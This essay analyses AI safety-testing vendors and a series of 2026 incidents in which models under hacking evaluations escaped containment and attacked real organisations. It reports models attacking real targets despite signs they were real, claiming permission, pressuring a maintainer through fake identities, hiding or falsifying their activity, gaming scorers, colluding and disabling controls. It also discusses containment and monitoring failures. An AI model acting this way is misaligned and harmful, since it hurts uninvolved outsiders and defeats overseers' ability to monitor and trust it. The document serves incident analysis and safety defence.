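Staffing may matter more than money. Black Forest Labs has about 50 employees, according to Alice. An expert in one type of online abuse might be essential there for a few weeks before a release and have little to do the rest of the year. An outside firm can keep that person busy with other clients.

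I think this argument is convincing for building attacks, and much weaker for everything that happens before and after them.

### What a client still has to do itself

Before testers can attack a model, someone has to decide which results would be bad. Cohere ranks harms by how likely and how severe they are for its business customers. It rates a discriminatory summary of a job applicant's CV as high on both counts. It considers malware more severe but unlikely, because employers control what staff do with their tools. Cohere notes that the same models would carry different risks in a consumer chatbot, so a tester couldn't simply reuse another client's list. IBM says it has made similar choices in about 80 policies on how its Granite models should answer sensitive questions.

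These choices are open to dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Cohere came last with 8%, while the median was 18% and Anthropic scored highest with 34%. Cohere argues that research on such risks is immature and that it should concentrate on harms it can measure today, and its low score partly reflects that decision. If the decision is wrong, more tests of child-safety filters won't correct it.

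Cohere also decides for itself when a model is good enough. Its "bright line" is that a new version must show no significant regression from the previous one, and its chief scientist has the final say. Under this rule, a weakness already in the old model can remain in the new one even if an outside tester reports it.

Fixing what a tester finds is usually harder than buying the test. Amazon, a much larger client, had Chatterbox Labs, now part of Red Hat, test its Nova 2 models throughout training. *Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, reports that adding more safety data didn't steadily improve the models' defences. The team also had to stop the models refusing harmless requests. One intermediate version resisted a set of attacks slightly better than a later version that was better at programming. A tester can measure this trade-off, but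 someone at the developer has to choose between the versions.

Companies can now buy some repairs too. Alice and AI21, another developer, retrained Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which they could do because its weights are public. They claimed that the model became 41 points more resistant to prompt injection without losing ability, though a buyer would still want someone other than Alice to confirm the 41-point gain.

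The Amazon project is also a good example of how to retest. Chatterbox's software ran inside Amazon's network and attacked each version of the models, and the two teams met every two weeks. Two late versions had similar average attack success rates but different weaknesses, so a single test before release could easily have missed a change. Cohere does a more limited version of this in-house. It turned the results of one red-teaming exercise into a test of whether a model still follows safety instructions after someone rewords them, and ran that test on later models. Such a test catches old problems that return, but an outside firm is still needed to find new ones.

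Finally, the client has to judge the tester. Dupuy and colleagues had to update the automated judge that decided whether an attack had succeeded, and they kept its accuracy above 95%. That sounds high, but it can be too low for a well-protected model. Suppose 2% of attacks really succeed and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in both directions. It will report

$$0.02 \times 0.95 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.8\%$$

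and nearly three quarters of the reported successes will be mistakes. A small developer needs at least one person who can read a sample of the transcripts and notice this.

Test prompts also have to stay out of training. Chatterbox never showed the prompts to Amazon staff, even those on the joint testing team. Cohere uses Alice's data for both training and evaluation, and Alice doesn't say whether the two sets are separate. Even if they are, the same experts may have written both, and Cohere's models could learn to resist Alice's style of attack better than anyone else's. An occasional test by a different firm would check for this.

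### Do the largest clients come first?

No tester seems to publish a waiting list or the order in which it serves clients, so there is no direct evidence that small developers have to wait. In January 2026 Alice claimed to have protected seven of the ten largest AI foundation models, according to TechIntelPro's *Alice Emerges as Safety Layer for AI and Social Platforms* (2026), and it still took on Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Cinder tested five models for Black Forest Labs at several stages of development, which is thorough for such a small client.

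Testers also have reasons to accept small clients. Lakera, a security firm that red-teamed a Cohere model, said the work gave it "unique insights" into language models. Small developers may be more willing to appear in a case study, which helps the tester find customers.

The market for testing models' hacking ability is different. HiddenLayer, another security vendor, wrote when Google's Gemini 1.5 was current that almost all outside testing for dangerous capabilities was done on frontier laboratories' models. Irregular's confirmed clients are still frontier laboratories. The most likely reason is weak demand from other developers, since a company whose model is well behind the frontier learns little from an expensive test that has already been run on better models.

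This reasoning fails once a smaller developer's model matches last year's frontier models, particularly if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards. By then the testers' best people may be busy with the next flagship model. Testers already complain of having too little time with each model. If capacity stays that tight, I expect a small developer's first serious hacking test to be the one that gets postponed.

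## How models under test at Irregular reached real companies in 2026

In 2026, models from four developers broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests built by Irregular. The tests were supposed to run inside closed simulations, but a mistake in the set-up left the simulations connected to the internet, and some models searched for their targets there.

The fullest early account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, from 30 July 2026. Anthropic had given Claude capture-the-flag tasks, telling it that the environment was a simulation with no internet access and setting no limits on where it could look for the flag. But the machines in Irregular's environment were connected to the internet, so a model that got stuck in the simulation could reach real systems after being told that everything it could reach was simulated.

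Anthropic blamed "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". Neither company has explained what each understood. Irregular considers controlled internet access necessary for some realistic tests. It may therefore have prepared the environment for a test with internet access while Anthropic wrote the prompt for a test without it, but this is a guess.

A second mistake in the scenario about a malicious employee was that the fictional company's name matched a real website's domain. The models had the correct internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation, but in a few the model attacked the real website.

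Anthropic had also switched off the filters and monitoring that protect its released models. It believes these would have blocked the attacks. The models still had their safety training, so they weren't helpful-only versions.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into a real organisation. The earliest dated from April. The six runs made up three incidents, each with a different model and a different fictional scenario:

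| Model | Runs | Type of intrusion | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Stole credentials from a company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems | Suspected that the internet was real, then decided it was simulated |
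| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic considered the Opus 4.7 incident the most serious. All four runs in that incident came from the scenario with the clashing name. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*, which draws on a longer analysis Anthropic published in September, reports that the model also downloaded chat histories and deleted a user account. In two of the four runs, Opus reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

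Early in its run, Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because it took the systems' 2026 date as a sign of staging. The package stayed online for about an hour. One of the systems that ran it was a malware scanner at a security company that Mythos had not targeted or previously identified. Mythos used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's infrastructure.

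The internal research model's intended target shut down after 24 hours, which made the task impossible. The model stopped its attack only after it had broken into real systems, and Anthropic acknowledged that the model should have stopped sooner.

In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its first review had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January and attributes it to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SC Media, the model accidentally disabled its own target, then tried and failed eight times to end the task. It then attacked a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and viewed one person's personal information.

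After this discovery, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly reassuring about Anthropic's own records. However, there may have been milder cases, and Anthropic relied on its own model to review its models' conduct.

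In at least three of the four incidents, the model was failing at its assigned task before it went outside the test environment. A broken target is an ordinary fault that only wastes the run in a closed test, but on an open network it can lead a persistent model to look elsewhere. Anthropic now requires its outside testers to confirm whether a task can be completed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

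### Why most of the models carried on

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (whether a model's aims and judgement are what its developer intended). By the end of August, it blamed both. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

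Much of the evidence about the models' reasoning comes from resampling. Researchers restart a recorded run from a chosen point, this time in a simulated environment, and repeat it to see how often the model behaves the same way. SC Media reports that Mythos 5 treated the results of its own actions as signs of a real system 1% of the time, labelled them simulated 72% of the time, and ignored the question in the other 27%. Separate copies of Mythos that saw the same results without the rest of the run judged 79% of them to be real. Mythos could therefore recognise the evidence, but usually didn't while trying to capture the flag.

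Opus 4.7, by contrast, acknowledged 89% of the time that the environment was real. But it claimed 75% of the time that it had permission to attack, so better awareness of its surroundings would not have been enough to stop it.

Mythos never carried out the attack when Anthropic told it unambiguously that its actions affected the real internet. Strengthening the evidence in the transcript that the environment was real was much less effective, raising the share of runs in which Mythos acknowledged possible real-world harm only from 10% to 17%.

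This makes the false prompt look like one of the most important causes, along with the open connection. But it doesn't entirely excuse the models, because Mythos had to register accounts with real services to publish its package. Anthropic thinks a person would probably have realised by then that this was no longer just an evaluation.

Of the first three models, only the newest stopped when it recognised a real target. Anthropic cautioned against reading much into this, since the models faced different tasks. The resampling experiments are somewhat better evidence of progress, because Anthropic put newer models in the same situations. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved better in these experiments, though the company found no definitive cause of the problem in its training.

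### The cases at OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had attacked the real website with the clashing name. The model exploited a basic flaw and also found and used credentials for the site. Like Claude, it had been told it had no internet access. At that point, Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's data, but its audit was still under way.

Much less is known about Meta's case. Meta confirmed in the first week of August that one of its models had broken into a company during an Irregular test, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* and later reporting.

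Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, it guessed some passwords and found others in a public collection. Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said Gemini mistook the websites for part of the test and stopped in all three cases. This was better than what Opus 4.7 did, although Gemini stopped only after it had gained access.

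TechRadar suggested that Google's incident might be the earliest, but Anthropic's cases in January and April came before it.

### From discovery to disclosure

Irregular didn't discover the fault itself. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a separate test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to check its own records, and the rest followed:

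| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all its cyber tests the same day |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies its first three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, though it can't reach one of them |
| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies Google |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its first account |
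| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| By 7 August | Meta confirms its case |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its own account, and Anthropic finds its fourth incident |
| 9 September | Anthropic publishes the fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms its case |

Google therefore waited about seven weeks after Irregular told it about the intrusions, and the public learned of them roughly four months after they happened. Google doesn't appear to have explained the delay. In its public comments, it mentioned a bug in the test environment and said the model stopped, which may be why it considered the matter minor. Irregular told reporters that Google's case was "the same issue that was already reported", but neither Google's involvement nor the three companies that Gemini entered had been publicly reported before.

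In early August The Record asked Irregular whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected. Irregular declined to give details, although it later said it had already notified all the relevant developers by then. In its August account, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google, a fourth affected developer, had made none. Later in the same account, Irregular wrote, accurately, that it had allowed time for only "some of the relevant parties" to finish their disclosures. Readers could not tell from the two phrases that another developer was involved.

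The organisations that the models attacked knew even less. The two that Anthropic managed to reach in July hadn't noticed the intrusions. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security firm ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that a criminal complaint from a victim could oblige prosecutors to investigate. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta didn't answer The Record's questions about whether law enforcement had contacted them.

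### One scenario or several?

Irregular traced the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", the one with the clashing company name. It argued that the customers' later disclosures were therefore "not materially separate incidents".

This conflicts with Anthropic's statement that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario. The clashing name explains Opus 4.7's attacks on one company and OpenAI's case, but not why Mythos published a malicious package or why the internal research model scanned thousands of addresses. It probably doesn't explain Google's case either, since one name could hardly have led Gemini to all three companies it entered.

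The two accounts partly agree if "issue" means the open internet connection. A single network fault could have affected several scenarios, and an Irregular spokesperson called the problem "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular would then be right that there was one underlying fault but wrong that it came from a single scenario.

The right fix depends on where the fault lay. Irregular could fix a fault in one scenario by disabling that scenario or renaming the company in it. But a fault in the network set-up would make every scenario that used it unsafe, whatever names they contained. Irregular's response suggests the wider problem. Besides disabling the affected evaluation, the firm cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party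 model testers* (2026).

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar criticism in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*: "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". The AI Incident Database, an independent catalogue, also lists the Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 cases separately on its *Irregular* page. For the organisations that the models broke into, these were separate incidents.

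Woodward also objected that Irregular had given three explanations for the name clash when only one could be the actual cause. Irregular had blamed human oversight, said the real domain was little known, and warned that new domains can appear after a test has been designed. The first two could both be true, because an employee could easily have overlooked an obscure domain. But the third is a different explanation, and Irregular never said when the domain was registered. If it already existed when the test was designed, checking for new domains wouldn't have helped, and the original check needed to be better.

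Irregular said it had no evidence of breaches at its customers, which are the AI developers. That statement doesn't cover the companies that the developers' models attacked, which did have breaches.

Woodward's most important complaint was that nobody outside Irregular could verify the account. It gave no dates for the failures, no total number of incidents, no names of people responsible for the fixes and no standard for judging whether the fixes had worked. The Record added that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the affected third parties, but this seems unfair, since Irregular says on its website that it ensured they were notified.

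In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave a little more detail in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He blamed human error and time pressure. The "isolation guards" had not been set up as intended, he said, and the fix was straightforward. He said the firm had solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day Irregular learned of it, because the known intrusions began in January and Irregular received Anthropic's warning in late July.

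### Finding six runs among 141,006

Irregular's main defence is that the attacks were hard to spot. They occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually late in a run, among the many legitimate attacks that monitoring tools also flag.

The arithmetic supports Irregular as far as random review is concerned. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If reviewers read a random share $f$ of the runs, their chance of missing all six is about $(1-f)^6$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they need

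$$f = 1-0.05^{1/6} \approx 39\%$$

This comes to about 55,400 runs. At ten minutes per run, which is quick for a record of several hundred turns, one person working full time would need roughly five years to review them.

Even then, the reviewers would probably miss something. Four of the six runs belonged to one incident, and the other two incidents had one run each:

| Share of runs reviewed | Runs | Chance of seeing at least one of the six | Chance of seeing all three incidents |
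|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Almost none |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | About 55,400 | 95% | 13% |
| 50% | 70,503 | 98% | 23% |

These figures assume that a reviewer always recognises an attack on a real company. Irregular would also have been checking one round of tests at a time. In a round of 5,000 runs at the same average rate, there is only about a 19% chance of even one affected run, so most rounds would look clean to someone who read every transcript. (The rate comes from Anthropic's first review of all its relevant cyber tests, so the rate in Irregular's own tests may have been higher.)

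But random review is a poor way to find this kind of fault. The attacks on real companies were rare, while the open connection that made them possible was probably present in far more runs. Before a test begins, an engineer can check whether a machine that should be isolated can reach an outside server. The check takes very little time and doesn't require anyone to judge whether a particular attack is legitimate.

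Anthropic said that both it and Irregular could have examined transcripts or network records more thoroughly. It listed carefully validating all internet access before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

A simple filter can also reduce how much reviewers have to read. The first pass of Anthropic's later search looked for signs such as public internet addresses and flagged 9.2 million of 481 million transcripts, or 1.9%. If a filter flagged the same share of the 141,006 runs and missed none of the six, reviewers would have to read about 2,700 runs instead of 55,400. The real share would surely be higher for hacking tests, which contain more network activity than most transcripts. A filter can only flag transcripts it receives, which is why Anthropic's first review missed the January incident.

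Irregular's argument is stronger for tests that deliberately include internet access, because outside traffic is normal in those tests and a monitor has to work out which of it is harmful. But the tests that went wrong at Anthropic and OpenAI were meant to be offline, so any outside traffic should have raised an alarm.

Justin Elze, chief technology officer at the security consultancy TrustedSec, was unimpressed by the complaint about monitoring tools. "Seems like a problem you would have solved before offering your testing services", he told The Record. His criticism is harsh on a young field, but fair for a basic network check. Irregular described manual review as insufficient by itself but still necessary, so its plan to expand manual review is largely consistent with that position, though The Record saw a possible contradiction.

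In October, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary practices for running such tests. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, their suggestions include canaries, decoys that raise an alarm when a model touches something outside its permitted area. Canaries address Irregular's haystack problem because no legitimate attack in the test should reach them.

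Monitoring after a run also can't prevent harm. Even a perfect review the next morning would have found the malicious package only after it had run on 15 systems. A monitor has to cut the connection while the model is still working. ITPro reports that Anthropic now has a system that detects escapes or unexpected internet access and blocks them immediately.

### Realism against containment

A developer wants to know what a criminal could do with its model, and criminals use the internet to download tools, look up documentation, research victims and rent servers. Irregular argues that some threat scenarios lose their value without controlled internet access. A model that fails an offline test might have succeeded with one downloaded program, so its score may understate its abilities too much to support a claim that it is safe to release.

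The same access lets the model attack people who never agreed to take part. With the safeguards off and the model's abilities still unknown, testers can't assume it will do little damage. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in its own test, and those models also took unauthorised actions on outside systems.

A realistic simulation makes this conflict harder to resolve. Designers give fictional companies believable names, staff documents and websites so that the task resembles a real attack. When they do this well, a model can't easily tell the simulation from the real world. Anthropic acknowledged that a realistic target isn't clear evidence to a model that it has left the exercise. A convincing simulation therefore needs especially reliable isolation, because the model's own judgement is a weak safeguard if isolation fails.

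An honest prompt would help, as the Mythos experiment showed, but it could also change the result. A model that believes its actions affect real people may hold back, and then the tester learns less about how well it could hack for someone who had removed its reluctance to cause harm. One compromise is to tell the model exactly which systems it may attack, without saying whether they are real. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

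Testers can also allow some outside access and block the rest. The US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted addresses, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. A model could then download common tools from approved sites but couldn't contact an unrelated company. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker isn't limited to approved sites. The gateway is also software that a capable model may attack. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown flaw in this kind of gateway, a proxy for downloading software packages, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. The agencies seem aware of this risk. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* quotes their advice to expect that models will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities".

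The largest developers are mostly choosing containment for now. Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests at the end of August on condition that they run in hardened environments without internet access, under continuous monitoring. The model must also look for holes in the environment before a test, under close human supervision. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now trains frontier models without live internet access and regularly sets its strongest models to try to escape.

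Lahav and the UK institute still think controlled access may be the best way to test some abilities, and they are probably right that it measures them more accurately. But a developer can treat an offline score as a lower bound and be more cautious about release, while the companies that a model breaks into can't make a similar adjustment. Until testers can show that their gateways hold against the models they are testing, it makes sense to keep most hacking tests offline and accept less precise results.

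A better simulation can recover some of the lost realism. Anthropic has built a new test in which the model can complete its task only by doing harm on a simulated internet presented as real, so misbehavior there doesn't hurt outsiders. But the test works only if the model believes the simulated internet is real, and models already struggle to tell real systems from fake ones.

### One supplier, four developers

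Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argued that the breaches were mainly a supplier-management problem rather than a case of four companies losing control of their models. That is largely right about the cause, but Anthropic's findings on biased reasoning show that the models also contributed.

A shared supplier changes how failures are distributed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any test environment has a 10% chance of a serious containment fault in a given year. Four developers either run separate environments or use the same tester:

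| | Four separate environments | One shared environment |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of developers affected | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one is affected | 34% | 10% |
| Chance that all four are affected | 0.01% | 10% |

Sharing a specialist makes serious failures rarer but much larger, without raising the average number of affected developers. If the specialist is better at containment than the developers would be, that average falls and sharing is safer overall. The events of 2026 cast some doubt on whether Irregular was better, because checking a network connection is a basic precaution. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, told Semafor that it was a matter of "basic control measures".

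Sharing one client's discovery can protect the others. Suppose each of four developers has a 30% chance of noticing the fault in its own transcripts. If their chances are independent and the tester passes on every warning, the chance that all four learn of the fault is $1-0.7^4$, or 76%.

Irregular notified OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic, and told Google at around the same time. Google's case dated from May, and there is no sign that Google had noticed it. If the companies had not shared a tester, Anthropic's discovery would have given Google a reason to search its own records but no specific fault to look for.

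The first known intrusion was in January, but neither Irregular nor any of the four developers appears to have noticed the fault before late July. OpenAI's announcement about an unrelated failure finally led to the discovery. Each company may have assumed that another was watching. Anthropic has said that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

Warnings also help only if the tester can work out whom to warn. SC Media's commentary on testing contracts proposes that testers record the exact version and configuration used in every test, so that if they find a fault three months later, they can tell each client whether its runs were affected. Here Anthropic had to search its own transcripts, and it missed one incident the first time. Only Irregular can count the cases across all its clients, and it hasn't published a total.

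The failures don't seem to have driven investors away. In September, Globes' *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation* (2026) reported that the firm was seeking new funding. OpenAI published Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra that month, which might reflect confidence in the repairs or might equally reflect how few firms can do the work. A developer that left Irregular would have to find another tester with comparable tasks, and could no longer compare its new models' results with those of its earlier ones.

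### Two accounts still to come

In early August, Irregular promised a white paper on containment and safe cyber testing, and OpenAI said it would take part. Irregular later said the paper would cover standards for internet access, but gave no date. When Lahav spoke in November, Bloomberg noted that he had disclosed few technical details about what went wrong. The paper doesn't appear to have come out.

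METR's review of the Anthropic incidents also seems to be unpublished. The agreement announced on 9 September ran for an initial eight weeks, until early November, and the two sides can extend it. According to Reuters' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, METR was to get broad access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and to employees, who would be allowed to share confidential information.

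METR has meanwhile published two other pieces of work on Anthropic that are easy to confuse with this one. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. On 5 November, METR published an 11-week investigation of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this investigation as separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

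The incident review could settle some of the open questions, such as how many scenarios in Anthropic's tests had internet access and for how long, because METR can compare Anthropic's transcripts with the company's explanations. To find out what happened in the tests for OpenAI, Meta and Google, METR would need records from those companies or from Irregular, and it can't get those through its agreement with Anthropic.

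## Similar failures at a government institute, a developer and another contractor

Irregular, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and OpenAI all lost control of hacking tests in July 2026. AISI and OpenAI ran theirs in-house. In October, models under test at Trajectory Labs, a research company, attacked a real website. The failures at AISI and OpenAI suggest that weak containment is not mainly a problem of hired security firms.

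### The UK AI Security Institute's test

To compare two simulated networks, one existing and one new, AISI set seven models a hacking challenge on them in 122 runs. It gave the models internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

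In the most serious case, Mythos tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, Mythos edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm to anyone, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

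Mythos misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). Comparing these rates overstates the evidence for a difference between the models, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts and files. According to OpenAI, Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to one sustained line of activity by a single Mythos agent.

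The prompt listed the simulated networks the models could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it didn't cover what they could do on the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible cause. Anthropic may still be right that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet, but the partial statement in this prompt wasn't enough. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the model to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because models also misbehaved when they had the instructions they needed.

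On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the run within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines. The response was fast, but the activity had been going on for up to three days before the alert. The detection also involved some luck. Mythos was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the platform that hosted the project. In a test with open internet access, the same behaviour over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

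AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published its account by the following day, after notifying GitHub. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the accompanying 35-page technical report lists five possible contributing factors. AISI acknowledged that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

AISI already had finer network controls in all its other evaluations. It is now adding them to its simulated networks, along with monitoring that can block an action during a run. Staff must justify internet access each time. AISI is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour. It said it intended to have METR review the incident, but no review appears to have been published.

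### OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to exploit software vulnerabilities. The test was supposed to be closed to the outside except for a package-download service, but the agents escaped through a flaw in that service. They therefore defeated a control, whereas Irregular had left a connection open by mistake and AISI had opened one on purpose.

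According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks that ExploitGym's designers had unintentionally made impossible, because the vulnerability they were supposed to use couldn't be exploited. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented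 such a check.

Hugging Face's own security team detected and contained the intrusion, according to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The team later recovered records of about 17,600 actions taken by the attacker between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI published its first account on 21 July, eight days after the last of them. OpenAI also reported the flaw in the package service to the service's maker, which has since fixed it.

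Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. They found that the agents had put considerable effort into falsifying their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful, small-scale falsifications. This is a problem for any tester that relies on transcripts to find out what its models did. Network records that the models can't alter would be a safer first check, and network monitoring is what alerted AISI.

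METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or its planned fixes, so it provides good evidence of what the agents did but little evidence of whether OpenAI could now prevent or detect a similar attack.

### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI

By October, testers had detailed accounts of all these failures. Trajectory Labs still ran a test in which agents could reach the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation that develops the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Trajectory wanted to see whether agents would break rules when given an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to ten FrontierMath problems that don't exist, and repeatedly told them never to stop or give up.

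Trajectory identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this. The work seems to have been Trajectory's own research rather than a Google commission. Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* reports that Google knows about the results, but it is unclear whether the company has changed the model's protections.

On 20 October, about 40 agents began searching Epoch's site for administrator credentials and private evaluation logs. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy and a hotline where the agents could message its staff. TecnoAndroid's *Gemini* reports that in three hours the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, including some that impersonated Epoch employees. Trajectory discovered the activity by reading the agents' transcripts and told Epoch the next morning.

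The controls on that first day were weak. Google's standard protections for outside developers who use the model were on, but Trajectory had not asked for Epoch's consent or kept the agents away from the real site. Trajectory and Epoch then agreed to continue on a local copy. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and got back to the original site. Trajectory blocked one route after another, but the agents kept finding new ones.

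From 26 October, Epoch agreed to more experiments with internet access, and the agents sent over 65,000 further requests to the decoy. Trajectory also ran tests with no network. In all three complete runs, the agents disabled a fake control that appeared to be blocking their connection. These agents couldn't reach anyone, so disabling it did no harm.

According to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*, Trajectory suspended all its tests on 2 November. Epoch AI reported in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) that the agents had accessed no private data.

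At least one specific warning had not led to a fix. METR reported in August that OpenAI's agents communicated through a shared package service. In October, Trajectory's agents communicated through a shared store of software packages and exchanged ways around the restrictions.

One likely reason is that most of the summer's lessons were about hacking tests, while Trajectory was running an alignment test in which nobody had asked its agents to hack anything. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory has admitted it should have had Epoch's permission and more safeguards. The company now recommends strict isolation even for tests unrelated to cybersecurity.

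In October, Trajectory's agents tried to break into a website even though they had the standard protections. This also weakens a reassurance from August, when AISI and OpenAI both stressed that their tests used reduced safeguards and did not reflect ordinary use. But few ordinary users give a model an impossible task and forbid it to stop, so Trajectory's test is weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice.

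### Detection and disclosure compared

| Tester | Who detected it | Time to detection | Who was told | What was published | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular (security firm) | Anthropic, a client | About six months after the first known intrusion | Affected developers, and the affected organisations that could be reached | Accounts by Irregular, Anthropic and OpenAI, and statements from Meta and Google | Evaluation disabled, internet access cut until new containment is ready |
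| AISI (government institute) | Its own security team | Up to three days | OpenAI, GitHub and other affected parties | Summary and technical report, within about a week of detection | Tighter network controls, live monitoring, audit of past tests |
| OpenAI (developer) | Hugging Face, the target | Days | The package service's maker, about the flaw | Accounts by OpenAI and Hugging Face, and METR's investigation | Flaw fixed, review of outside testing, frontier training without live internet |
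| Trajectory Labs (research company) | Epoch AI, the target, and then Trajectory | Apparently the same day for Epoch, by the next morning for Trajectory | Epoch and Google | Reports by Trajectory and Epoch, by mid-November | Tests moved to a copy, then suspended |

Hired security firms are not the only organizations with weak containment. AISI is a government body that publishes guidelines on isolating models, and OpenAI has far more money and staff than Irregular. Neither prevented its models from acting against outsiders.

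Broken or impossible tasks played a part in all four cases, by accident at Irregular, AISI and OpenAI and by design at Trajectory, so they are a more useful warning sign than the type of tester. Anthropic now requires outside testers to confirm that a task can be completed, which is a sensible precaution for others too. If a test requires an impossible task, the tester should expect the model to look for a way out of the test environment and isolate it accordingly.

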